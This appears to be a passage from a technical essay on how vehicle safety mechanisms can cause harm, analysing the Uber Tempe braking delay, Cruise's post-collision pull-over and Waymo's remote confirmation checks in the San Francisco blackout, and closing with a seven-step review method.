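Analysts **identify unsafe control actions** by asking when each command could lead to a hazard. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) lists four ways this can happen. They form the rows below, and the second column applies them to Uber's rule.

| How a command can be unsafe | When "suppress braking for one second" leads to a hazard |
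|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A false alarm makes the car brake hard with another vehicle close behind |
| Given when it is unsafe | A real person is in the car's path and the operator is not watching |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The delay starts after braking has begun, so the car releases the brakes and must apply them again |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The delay ends before the software can rule out a false alarm, or continues after it has confirmed the danger |

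The second row describes the hazard in the Tempe crash. A team can find it by asking, "When would suppressing braking be dangerous?" Uber's stated concern, false alarms, belongs in the first row. A team that started from that concern might never have asked the opposite question, but it has to answer both to complete the table.

Slides from IPA, a Japanese information-technology agency, break an unsafe control action into the controller, the command, whether the controller gives it, and the context. For the Tempe crash, the statement would be "Uber's driving system suppresses braking when a person is in the car's path and the operator is looking away." The context describes the conditions for harm without mentioning a crash, so it can serve as an operating regime for paired runs.

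**Identify loss scenarios.** In the final step, analysts work out why the unsafe action might occur and why a safe command might not work. The software could confirm the hazard too late because it keeps discarding an object's earlier positions. The operator could fail to brake because she is looking at a phone, because she trusts the car, or because nothing alerts her that the car has held back from braking. This step relies heavily on the analysts' imagination. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to build the scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps easier for reviewers to find.

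### How much of this is hindsight?

The right row of the table is easy to fill in after the crash. Before it, Uber's engineers would have had to analyse every command the car could give, and most of the resulting entries would never have led to an accident. They might not even have listed the delay as a command. They could still have found the problem under "brake", as a command given too late or not at all, but it would have been one entry among many.

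Uber knew that the delay could apply to real emergencies, and it relied on the operator to handle them. To persuade the company to remove this hazard, a review would have had to both identify it and show that relying on the operator was inadequate.

There was evidence for that before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber occasionally checked camera footage and found 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The company usually checked only after somebody reported a possible infraction, so the real number may well have been higher. The stopping distances of 42 m and 22 m could also have been calculated from Uber's braking limits and the car's ordinary performance. An analyst could have combined these facts in 2017 without imagining the exact events in Tempe.

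### The cost of braking for nothing

Uber still had good reason to worry about false alarms. If two cars travel at 45 mph one second apart and the first brakes to a stop, the second driver will hit it if they take 1.5 seconds to react and brake equally hard.

Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking, and some of the drivers behind may have failed to notice a test car that was stopping properly. The cars also used the delay for at least part of that period, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how many rear-end crashes it prevented.

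A made-up example shows how the balance can change. It has 1,000 false alarms for every real emergency, and one needless emergency stop in 500 causes a rear-end crash, so braking immediately would cause two rear-end crashes per real emergency. In this example, the delay prevents both but leaves the real emergency to the operator. An attentive operator fails to prevent a collision with a pedestrian 5 percent of the time, and one who is looking away always fails. A pedestrian collision counts as ten times as harmful as a rear-end crash.

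| Operator | Harm from immediate braking | Harm with the delay | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always attentive | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Looking away 34 percent of the time | 2 | 3.7 | +1.7 |

The delay reduces total harm when the operator is attentive, but increases it when the operator looks away as often as the one in Tempe did. This result depends on the invented numbers, but a company that measured only false alarms would see a benefit in both cases.

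Engineers can also reduce both risks at once. Better tracking gives the software more time to distinguish a real hazard from a false one. Braking gently during the check would slow the car before the hazard is confirmed and give following drivers some warning. At 3 m/s², one second of braking reduces the car's speed by about 7 mph.

After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. It also began to allow braking that could only lessen an impact, not prevent it, let braking force build up four times as fast, and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber replayed the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it.

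Uber also reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies after these changes. That is encouraging, but the NTSB relied on the company's own statement, and the new tests took place on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. A car at that speed can stop in about 7 m, so its software can wait until the hazard is much closer before braking. The trade-off is harder at 45 mph because the software has to decide from farther away and with less certainty.

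## The Cruise crash in San Francisco and the pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. The car was pulling over, which Cruise's designers intended as a safe way to end a minor collision. The software treated this collision as minor because it had misjudged where the car hit her. The car did its worst damage after the collision, whereas at Tempe, Uber's rules held back the brakes before the impact.

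The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise. Cruise filed the analysis with a California regulator as an attachment to a law firm's report (Cruise, 2024), and much of the technical detail was blacked out. The readable parts show that a deep-learning model predicted how people and vehicles would move. The software that recognised objects was very probably learned too. Engineers appear to have written the post-collision rules by hand.

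In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two documents into one timeline. He advises readers to assume that both present the most favourable picture possible, because Cruise commissioned them while trying to win back the trust of the public and regulators.

### From the first impact to the final stop

The pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

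| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands face down, 21.5 feet in front of the Cruise car |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
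| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the Cruise car might have done so even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have avoided her completely. By then, more than two seconds had passed since the Nissan hit her, which happened in view of the Cruise car's cameras.

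Koopman also points out that the car accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because the learned model predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. The software later predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked them only for conflicts with the car's own route, so it did not account for what would happen if the Nissan hit her.

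The pull-over began when the car was stopped with a person underneath it, so it did not contribute to the first impact. Exponent says an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

### How the software chose to pull over

When the car's sensors registered a contact above a certain threshold, the software estimated the severity of the collision using the type of object and whether the impact was on the front, rear, left or right. After a more severe collision, the car made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a less severe one, it made an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road.

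The car did not reliably recognise the pedestrian as she tumbled, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her. This did not affect the choice of manoeuvre, because Cruise's rules treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible person.

The rules had no similar protection against a wrong location. The software used the object's tracked position just before impact to determine which side of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was lying so close to the bumper that the car's body hid most of her from the lidars used for tracking. They detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact, and selected the pull-over manoeuvre.

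The car had stopped in the outermost lane, which already met the manoeuvre's location requirement, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software kept searching for a better place to stop. If either the map or the detected impact location had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

During the dragging, a side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. A different safety mechanism, which checks for faulty equipment, stopped the car early. Her leg was interfering with a rear wheel, so that wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. According to Luu's notes on the law firm's report, the car diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor. It could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

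### Minimal risk conditions

A *minimal risk condition* is the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. Koopman notes that the standard from SAE, an engineering standards body, describes it as a "stable stopped" condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible.

Cruise's cars had several ways to reach such a condition after a fault, depending on what still worked. The preferred option was to pull over at the side of the road, which a car with degraded performance could do if it still drove well enough. A car that had lost part of its main driving system could slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, and one that had lost all of it would stop quickly in its lane.

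After a minor collision, that preference is usually sensible. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, its passengers may step out into traffic, and it can block an ambulance or fire engine. In December 2022, ten months before the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Cruise vehicles that braked too hard or became immobilised (*ODI Resume*, 2024).

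Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving quickly. That is plausible but unproven. The recalled software dates from October 2021, so criticism from 2022 and 2023 could more easily explain why Cruise kept the pull-over rule than why it adopted it.

Neither response is safe after every collision, as three hypothetical cases show:

| Situation | Stop in place | Pull over |
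|---|---|---|
| A van scrapes the car's door on a fast road, and nobody is outside either vehicle | Traffic behind may hit the car | Better, if the shoulder is clear |
| The car runs over a pedestrian at a city junction | Better, because rescuers can lift the car off her | Drags her |
| The car hits a motorcyclist on an unlit motorway and loses track of him | Traffic may hit the car and push it over him | May drag him |

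In the motorway case, the car needs more information before it can choose, and waiting for it is also dangerous. Zhong and colleagues' list of fallbacks for robots begins with a safe stop, but the car may have no safe way to stop.

The pull-over is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught on it. Human drivers rarely need to state this condition, because they usually know when they have just run someone over. Cruise's staff recognised the problem as soon as they discussed it. According to Luu's notes, someone at a meeting between Cruise and NHTSA the day after the crash remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath, though participants disagree about who said it. Before that meeting, a Cruise engineer had explained the movement as the designed response to a minor collision. Both remarks were right, but the post-collision rule made no exception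 for a pedestrian under the car.

### The recall

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The company reviewed its driving records and ran simulations for about three weeks. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this software once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

According to the law firm's report, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles in total. At the estimated rate, the chance of even one such event in five million miles would be between 5 and 40 percent, so a clean record over that distance would have been weak evidence that the manoeuvre was safe. A large fleet drives enough miles to meet rare cases regularly, though Cruise's chief executive may have been right about the frequency when he reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge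 case".

Cruise updated the software and said the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Anchorage Daily News' *GM's Cruise recalls all its driverless cars after pedestrian hit and dragged* (2023) reports that the update was supposed to make cars better at choosing whether to stay in place or move out of traffic, depending on the crash. Cars would therefore still pull over after some collisions.

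Cruise did not publish the new rule. It might have improved the estimate of where the car was hit, required an emergency stop after more kinds of impact, or added a check for people underneath. A better estimate of the impact point would prevent a repeat of this crash, but it wouldn't help someone who really was hit by the side of the car and then fell under a wheel.

The real crash and the simulation of the new software together amount to a paired run. The simplest way to score such pairs is to count harmful outcomes, but that would classify this case as unresolved harm and show no effect from the manoeuvre, because the pedestrian was injured with or without the pull-over. Detecting the extra injury that the dragging caused requires a measure of severity.

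California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had not clearly told officials about the dragging. NHTSA later closed its investigation of how the cars behaved around pedestrians, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The revised rule therefore has no long record of driverless use.

### A safety case for the pull-over

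A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones that evidence can settle. Industry standards prescribe fuller formats, but the essential parts are the claims, the evidence for them, the reasoning that connects them, and the assumptions behind that reasoning. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons any of these parts might fail.

Exponent examined Cruise's justification for where its cars could pull over, but the justification is blacked out in the published report. The argument below is a reconstruction based on the crash and the design that Exponent describes, not Cruise's own safety case.

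**Top claim:** after a collision, the car reaches a safe state without injuring anyone further.

Three other claims support this one: that the car detects the collision and locates the impact (detection), selects the right response (classification), and can pull over safely (manoeuvre).

| Claim | Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The lidars cannot see a person lying close to the bumper | Crash tests with dummies in many positions, comparing the recorded impact point with the real one |
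| Detection | The object entered the lane too late for reliable tracking | The same comparison for objects that appear less than a second before impact |
| Classification | An error in the impact location turns an emergency stop into a pull-over | Tests that feed in wrong or uncertain locations and show that the car stays put |
| Classification | A person struck by the side of the car can also fall under it | Injury records and dummy tests showing where people end up after side impacts |
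| Manoeuvre | Someone is under the car or caught on it | Trials of an underbody sensor or other check, with and without a dummy underneath |
| Manoeuvre | The map is wrong, so the car moves when it has no need to | Simulations with deliberately corrupted maps |
| Manoeuvre | The car mistakes a trapped person for a faulty wheel sensor and keeps going | Measurements of how far it moves before resistance at a wheel stops it |

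Some of these defeaters contradict a claim directly. Others challenge the evidence for a claim without disputing the claim itself. For example, if Cruise had tested collision detection only with standing dummies, the results would provide little evidence about collisions with someone lying in the road. A reviewer can also accept the evidence as accurate but dispute what it proves. NHTSA examined 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one. Records of the other encounters may show that the cars usually avoid pedestrians, but they provide almost no evidence of what the cars do after hitting one.

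The reviewer keeps each defeater open until the developers produce evidence against it, change the design, or narrow the claim. For example, they could claim only that the car can safely pull over after a collision with another vehicle when nobody is outside, which is much easier to support than the original claim. If a defeater remains, the safety case should state how often the problem is likely to occur and who accepted that risk.

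An answer to one defeater can have a defeater of its own. Suppose developers respond to the possibility of a trapped person by saying the car never pulls over after a frontal impact. That answer relies on the car correctly detecting which impacts are frontal, so the lidar's blind area near the bumper defeats it. A reviewer who checked each row of the table separately could miss this connection.

The connection can also make a risk estimate far too low. If the software gets the impact location wrong in 1 percent of collisions and someone ends up under the car in 1 percent, multiplying the two rates gives one collision in 10,000 with both problems. But the lidars have trouble detecting a person on the ground near the bumper, so the software may get the location wrong more often when someone is under the car. If it does so in half of those collisions, both problems occur together in one collision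 in 200, or 50 times as often.

Engineers could have identified the important defeaters in that table before October 2023, even though the complete sequence, with the Nissan and the mislabelled lane, would have been hard to predict. They could have found the lidar's blind area from the positions of the sensors, and "someone is under the car" is a natural answer to the STPA question of when a command to pull over would be unsafe. As at Uber, a reviewer who identified these defeaters would still have had to persuade the company to act on them.

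### A condition for every starting state

A developer who claims that a fallback is safe has to specify the conditions in which it starts. Pulling over involves the same steering and acceleration whether the lane is empty or a person is under the car, so testing the manoeuvre on a clear road proves only that the car can perform it. The fallback has to be safe from every state in which it could take over, as Wan and colleagues also require for runtime assurance.

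For the pull-over, let $R$ be the set of states from which the manoeuvre injures nobody further. The software can't observe the true state, only a set of sensor readings $y$. Many true states may be consistent with those readings, and if $S(y)$ is the set of all of them, the strict condition for pulling over is

$$S(y) \subseteq R.$$

In San Francisco, the sensor readings were consistent with either an object beside the car or a person beneath it. The software apparently acted only on the possibility of an object beside the car. Under the strict condition, the possibility of a person beneath the car would have been enough to stop it from moving.

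The strict condition may be too demanding, because a car can seldom rule out every dangerous state. A less demanding rule compares the expected harm of the two responses. Let $q$ be the probability, given the sensor readings, that someone is under the car, and $s$ the probability that staying put leads to another crash. If $H_d$ is the harm from dragging a person and $H_s$ the harm from the second crash, pulling over is better when

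$$q H_d < s H_s,$$

ignoring the other risks of moving. If the two harms are equally bad and staying put leads to another crash one time in 1,000, the car should pull over only if the chance of a trapped person is below one in 1,000. After a scrape with a van, it may well be. After the car has hit a small unidentified object and lost track of it, the chance is almost certainly much higher.

Better sensing lets the car pull over more often without dragging anyone. If its readings were the same with and without a person underneath, it could avoid dragging people only by also refusing almost every harmless pull-over. A filter that can't tell ice from a dry road has the same limit. The Cruise car, however, had a camera image of the pedestrian's legs, a recent track of her before she disappeared, and later a wheel that wasn't turning properly. Its post-collision rule used none of these to recognise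 that she was underneath.

Koopman argues that after striking a possible pedestrian, the car should at least have waited for approval from staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre before moving again. It started moving a twentieth of a second after it stopped. The centre connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, when the pull-over was already under way.

A short wait adds little risk compared with staying put until help arrives. If the risk of another crash were constant, a ten-second wait would carry less than 1 percent of the risk of a 20-minute stop. The first few seconds are probably more dangerous than average, because drivers close behind have had no time to react, but the car also has the least information then about what it has hit.

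Remote approval can also fail, though. One remote operator later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the car's hood and hearing the bumps, yet the centre initially described the crash to Cruise as a "minor collision". A safety case that relies on remote operators would need trials showing how often and how quickly they recognise a trapped person from the video and audio they actually receive.

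## Waymo's confirmation checks in the San Francisco blackout

After the Cruise crash, Koopman argued that a car that may have hit a pedestrian should wait for remote staff to approve its next move. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already used a similar check at traffic lights without power. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that crossing is safe, then wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco prompted so many requests that the remote staff fell behind, leaving cars standing at intersections.

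In its public accounts of the blackout, Waymo doesn't say which parts of this process are learned. A trained network very probably recognises the traffic lights. The rule that a car must wait for an answer looks like a deliberate design choice. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, describes the checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment.

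### The evening of 20 December

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The main facts come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and the city's transport agency (SFMTA) wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the city's emergency management, fire and police departments.

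| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car in the way, which firefighters have to move |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and replies slow down |
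| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car on the way, and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city's reports of problem cars reach their peak |

The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged, so the backlog probably didn't cause that delay. The backlog is a more plausible cause in the other two cases, although neither filing explains why those cars had stopped. Reports peaked after the suspension, probably because cars already on the road still had to finish trips, park or drive back to a depot through dark intersections.

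### How many cars stopped

Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so no more than 829 can have stalled. A Waymo spokesperson gave The Voice of San Francisco a similar count of cars. Some accounts overstate the number. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, put it at over 1,500 in its summary of a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) repeats this. Waymo's filing does report 1,593 *stoppage events*, the CPUC's term for stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car can't proceed without outside help, but some cars stopped more than once.

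Not all of the 1,593 events were failed confirmation checks. Waymo says that some of the cars were stuck in congestion or behind another vehicle, and that only a manual review could establish whether a given car needed help. Waymo hasn't published a separate figure for dark signals.

The counts of manual retrievals are closer together. Waymo says over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63 that did not. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals, while KQED reports 62 by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders. According to city records, first responders moved cars in at least four incidents. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

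Waymo also says its cars "successfully traversed" more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This suggests the four-way-stop rule usually worked, but the figure doesn't separate prompt crossings from crossings after a long wait. A car that waited at an intersection for 20 minutes and then crossed could count as both a success and a stoppage event.

### How the queue fills

An invented example shows how a check that is harmless for one car can fail for a fleet. Six remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 720 an hour. On a normal day they receive 60 an hour, and each worker is busy about 8 percent of the time on average. If those requests arrive independently, only about one in 70,000 arrives when all six workers are busy.

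In a blackout, requests rise to 1,200 an hour and the backlog grows by 480 an hour. After three minutes, 24 cars are waiting and a new request takes two minutes to reach a worker, long enough to count as a stoppage event. After an hour, the wait is 40 minutes. Even if the lights then came back on and requests fell to 60 an hour, clearing the backlog would take another 44 minutes.

The backlog can't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose the 1,200 requests come from 600 cars that each send two an hour while they are moving. If $W$ cars are waiting, the backlog stops growing when

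$$2(600 - W) = 720,$$

which gives $W = 240$ and a wait of 20 minutes. The staff can keep 360 cars moving, and each car beyond that adds one to the number waiting. If confusing scenes double the time per request to a minute, the staff can keep only 180 cars moving. The other 420 then wait about 70 minutes each.

Even this version assumes that every answer frees a car. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith points out that pictures from that evening show some robotaxis blocking others. If a worker approves a car stuck behind another waiting car, the approved car still can't move and may have to ask again. Smith suggests that clearing such a jam could mean releasing cars in a particular order, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. He also speculated that poor handling of excess requests could make delays keep growing. Waymo later confirmed the backlog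 but hasn't said how its queue orders requests.

The blackout also strained the services that normally deal with a stuck car. City dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. A passenger quoted in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked home. The city's 911 operators handled about 40 percent more calls than on an average day.

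### What a test with one car would miss

Testing a single car in a simulated blackout would not have revealed any of this. The car would stop at the dark signal, an idle worker would answer within seconds, and the car would cross. Repeating the test ten thousand times would give the same result if each run began with an empty queue.

Experience on the road was misleading for a similar reason. According to CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026), Waymo's lawyer told regulators that the checks had worked in earlier, smaller outages. In the invented example, a fleet of 300 cars could get through the same blackout without a lasting backlog, but a fleet of 600 identical cars could not. A description of the operating regime therefore has to include how many cars need help at the same time, as well as what each car can see.

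A *fleet simulation* can include that number. Engineers would put several hundred simulated cars on a map of the city, switch off the signals in one district, and send every request to the same simulated staff. They could vary the fleet size, the length of the outage and the time per request, and record how long lanes stay blocked and how late emergency vehicles arrive. They would look for an inversion by running each scenario again with the checks off and comparing the results. The results would still depend on how realistically the simulator represents human drivers at dark intersections, and both runs would have to include the crossing errors that the checks are supposed to prevent.

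The simulation also needs a realistic figure for how fast people work under pressure, which a *load test* can provide. Engineers send the remote service artificial requests, with images as confusing as those from a real blackout, at a rising rate until waiting times become unacceptable. They should load the first-responder hotline and customer support at the same time, as would happen in a real emergency. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have also called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed retrieval crews, and a load test could include both.

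Drills with the emergency services test whether people at different organisations can reach each other and know what to do. San Francisco wants regulators to require tabletop exercises and, on request, exercises on the road, with plans that expand as the fleet grows. A drill might well have exposed the weakness of Waymo's hotline. During an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted the company.

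### Documented delays and possible injuries

The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stalled Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The three fire department cases come from dispatch records made at the time, so they are better evidence than videos on social media. The city believes its totals are too low because staff had more urgent work than writing reports, but acknowledges that the outage itself caused much of the disruption.

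Neither filing reports an injury caused by the stalled cars. It is reasonable to infer that they raised the risk of injury, because delays to ambulances and fire crews can lead to deaths. It is harder to tell whether the checks increased the total risk, since cars crossing without confirmation might have crashed. The passenger who walked home said many people were crossing on foot when his car stopped, and he thought it was "better safe than sorry".

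Suppose, for illustration, that cars without the checks would seriously injure someone once in 100,000 dark crossings, and that the checks prevent all of those injuries. In 7,000 crossings, they would prevent 0.07 injuries on average. A single delayed ambulance would outweigh that benefit if the delay had more than a 7 percent chance of seriously harming the patient. Nobody has published the real figures, so it is plausible but not demonstrated that the checks increased overall risk during the blackout. The cars' crash statistics would also not include this kind of harm, because it would happen to a patient elsewhere in the city.

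### Waymo's changes and the regulators' response

Waymo apologised at the March hearing and took responsibility for the "communication gaps". It now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director explained that cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). William Riggs, an engineering professor, had argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been free to cross without this check (quoted in Mass Transit, 2026, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis*).

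This amounts to switching the mechanism off in the conditions where it does harm, which is a good solution if staff recognise those conditions in time. On 20 December they would have had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in requests. However, cars in a marked region lose whatever protection the checks gave them, and the change would not help if an earthquake filled the same queue with requests unrelated to traffic lights. Waymo could also limit the wait, for example by having a car leave the traffic lane if nobody answers within a minute, although the Cruise crash shows that such a fallback needs conditions on when it applies.

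More staff would help in any kind of emergency. Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote operators for roughly 3,000 vehicles nationwide, but it would not say how many it had added for surges. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and the engineer Missy Cummings argue that companies with fleets above a certain size should have to show that they can handle large-scale failures before they get a permit.

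California has not gone that far. A 2024 state law required operators to set up, by July 2026, a hotline that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds, KQED reports. The CPUC's staff also asked Waymo in May for its procedures during major disruptions. When San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout in objecting to Waymo's expansion, the staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the expansion was approved on 14 August. Broader rules are still under discussion in a separate proceeding, where Waymo has argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needs to be addressed.

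The city has asked for the location and duration of each stop so that it can plan for the next emergency. Waymo treats that information as confidential. It initially claimed that the total number of stops was confidential too, but released it three weeks later.

### Other fleet-wide stops in 2026

On 31 March, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops and that minor collisions occurred. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026), and police reported no injuries. The public reports don't firmly establish the cause, but if the stops were a safety response to a central fault, Wuhan is the closer parallel to the blackout,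 because a response that may be sensible for one faulty car left at least 100 cars standing in traffic.

San Francisco had two smaller events. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. No safety check seems to have been involved, but one crowd delayed many cars at once. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November and immobilised at least five Waymo cars, by the mayor's count.

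Five days later, with more storms forecast, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service after several days of talks with the city, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Taking the cars off the road early prevents a queue of confirmation requests from forming, but it means cancelling rides. This works for forecast storms, but a substation fire or an earthquake can happen without warning, and the remote service would still have to handle whatever cars were out at the time.

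## What the cases share and how to build a review

In nearly every case so far, the safety mechanism relied on an assumption that its designers could have written in one sentence, and it caused harm or failed to protect people when that assumption was false. A review can start by listing these assumptions, which is much easier than listing every possible accident.

### The cases side by side

The table's last column separates inversions from single harmful events and from *loss of protection*, where the mechanism neither prevented nor caused the harm.

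| Mechanism | Hidden assumption | Condition that breaks it | Route to harm | Method that found it or could have | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1 plates | They stay fastened | One comes loose | Broken part | Asking what happens if a plate breaks off | Inversion |
| TCAS, Seattle | Aircraft continue in a straight line | Both crews level off 1,000 feet apart | Wrong belief | Paired simulation | Inversion in a stress test |
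| TCAS, late reversals | The crew obeys the advisory | A controller tells the crew the opposite | Conflict with another controller | Encounter modelling | Probably induced one collision |
| ACAS X | A late alert leaves enough time | Two aircraft close fast vertically | Wrong time | Search with two simulators | Single induced near-collisions |
| ACAS Xu networks | An early turn does no harm | A fast aircraft comes up behind a slow one | Unsafe from the current state | Working backwards from collisions | Single induced near-collisions |
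| Monitor for a learned driver | Coverage survives retraining | The driver changes | None; the monitor misses more crashes | Replaying each version with the monitor | Loss of protection |
| Braking filter | The road is dry | Ice, with a free lane beside the obstacle | Wrong belief | Paired runs with varied grip | Inversion in a worked example |
| Uber's braking delay | The operator is watching | The operator looks away | Wrong time | STPA | Mainly loss of protection |
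| Uber's shutdown of Volvo's braking | Uber's system or the operator will brake | Neither brakes in time | Conflict, avoided by removing one controller | STPA | Loss of protection |
| Cruise's pull-over | Nobody is under the car | A pedestrian is trapped | Wrong belief, then unsafe from the current state | Safety-case review | Extra injury in one crash |
| Waymo's confirmation checks | A remote worker answers quickly | A blackout affects many cars at once | Shared resource runs out | Fleet simulation and load test | Inversion plausible but unproven |

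Only the Seattle row rests on a measured increase in risk across a whole class of encounters.

The last column distinguishes loss of protection from inversion because they usually need opposite repairs. A monitor that misses crashes should act earlier or more often. If a mechanism causes crashes under some conditions, making it act more often under those conditions will cause more crashes.

The table contains five routes from a false assumption to harm, and each suggests a question for the designers:

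- The mechanism acts on a wrong belief about the state. What else could produce the same sensor readings?
- It acts at the wrong time. What if it acted two seconds earlier or later, or not at all?
- Its action is unsafe from the current state. Where must everybody be for the action to be harmless?
- It conflicts with another controller. Who else can command the same vehicle, and who yields?
- It uses a shared resource that runs out. What if every unit needs it at once?

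The plates at Fermi 1 fit none of these routes because they did harm without acting. Reviewers therefore also need to ask the older question of what happens when each part breaks.

### A review in seven steps

1. **List every safety mechanism.** Include delays, human confirmations, earlier repairs and decisions to switch something off. People often forget these because they don't look like safety equipment.
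2. **Write down its trigger, action and assumptions.** Include what makes the action stop. The five questions above bring out most of the assumptions.
3. **Negate each assumption.** "The road is dry" becomes "the road is icy", which is a candidate regime. Describe it by conditions that hold before the mechanism acts.
4. **Run paired tests.** State what "off" means, and count prevented, unresolved and induced harm separately. Record severity as well.
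5. **Search around the worst result.** Change one condition at a time until $D(c)$ changes sign, so that the regime has known edges. Then use directed search or verification to look for worse combinations.
6. **Estimate how often the regime arises.** Give a pessimistic figure as well as a best guess.
7. **Repair the mechanism, restrict its use, or accept the risk with reasons.** A repair goes back on the list at step 1.

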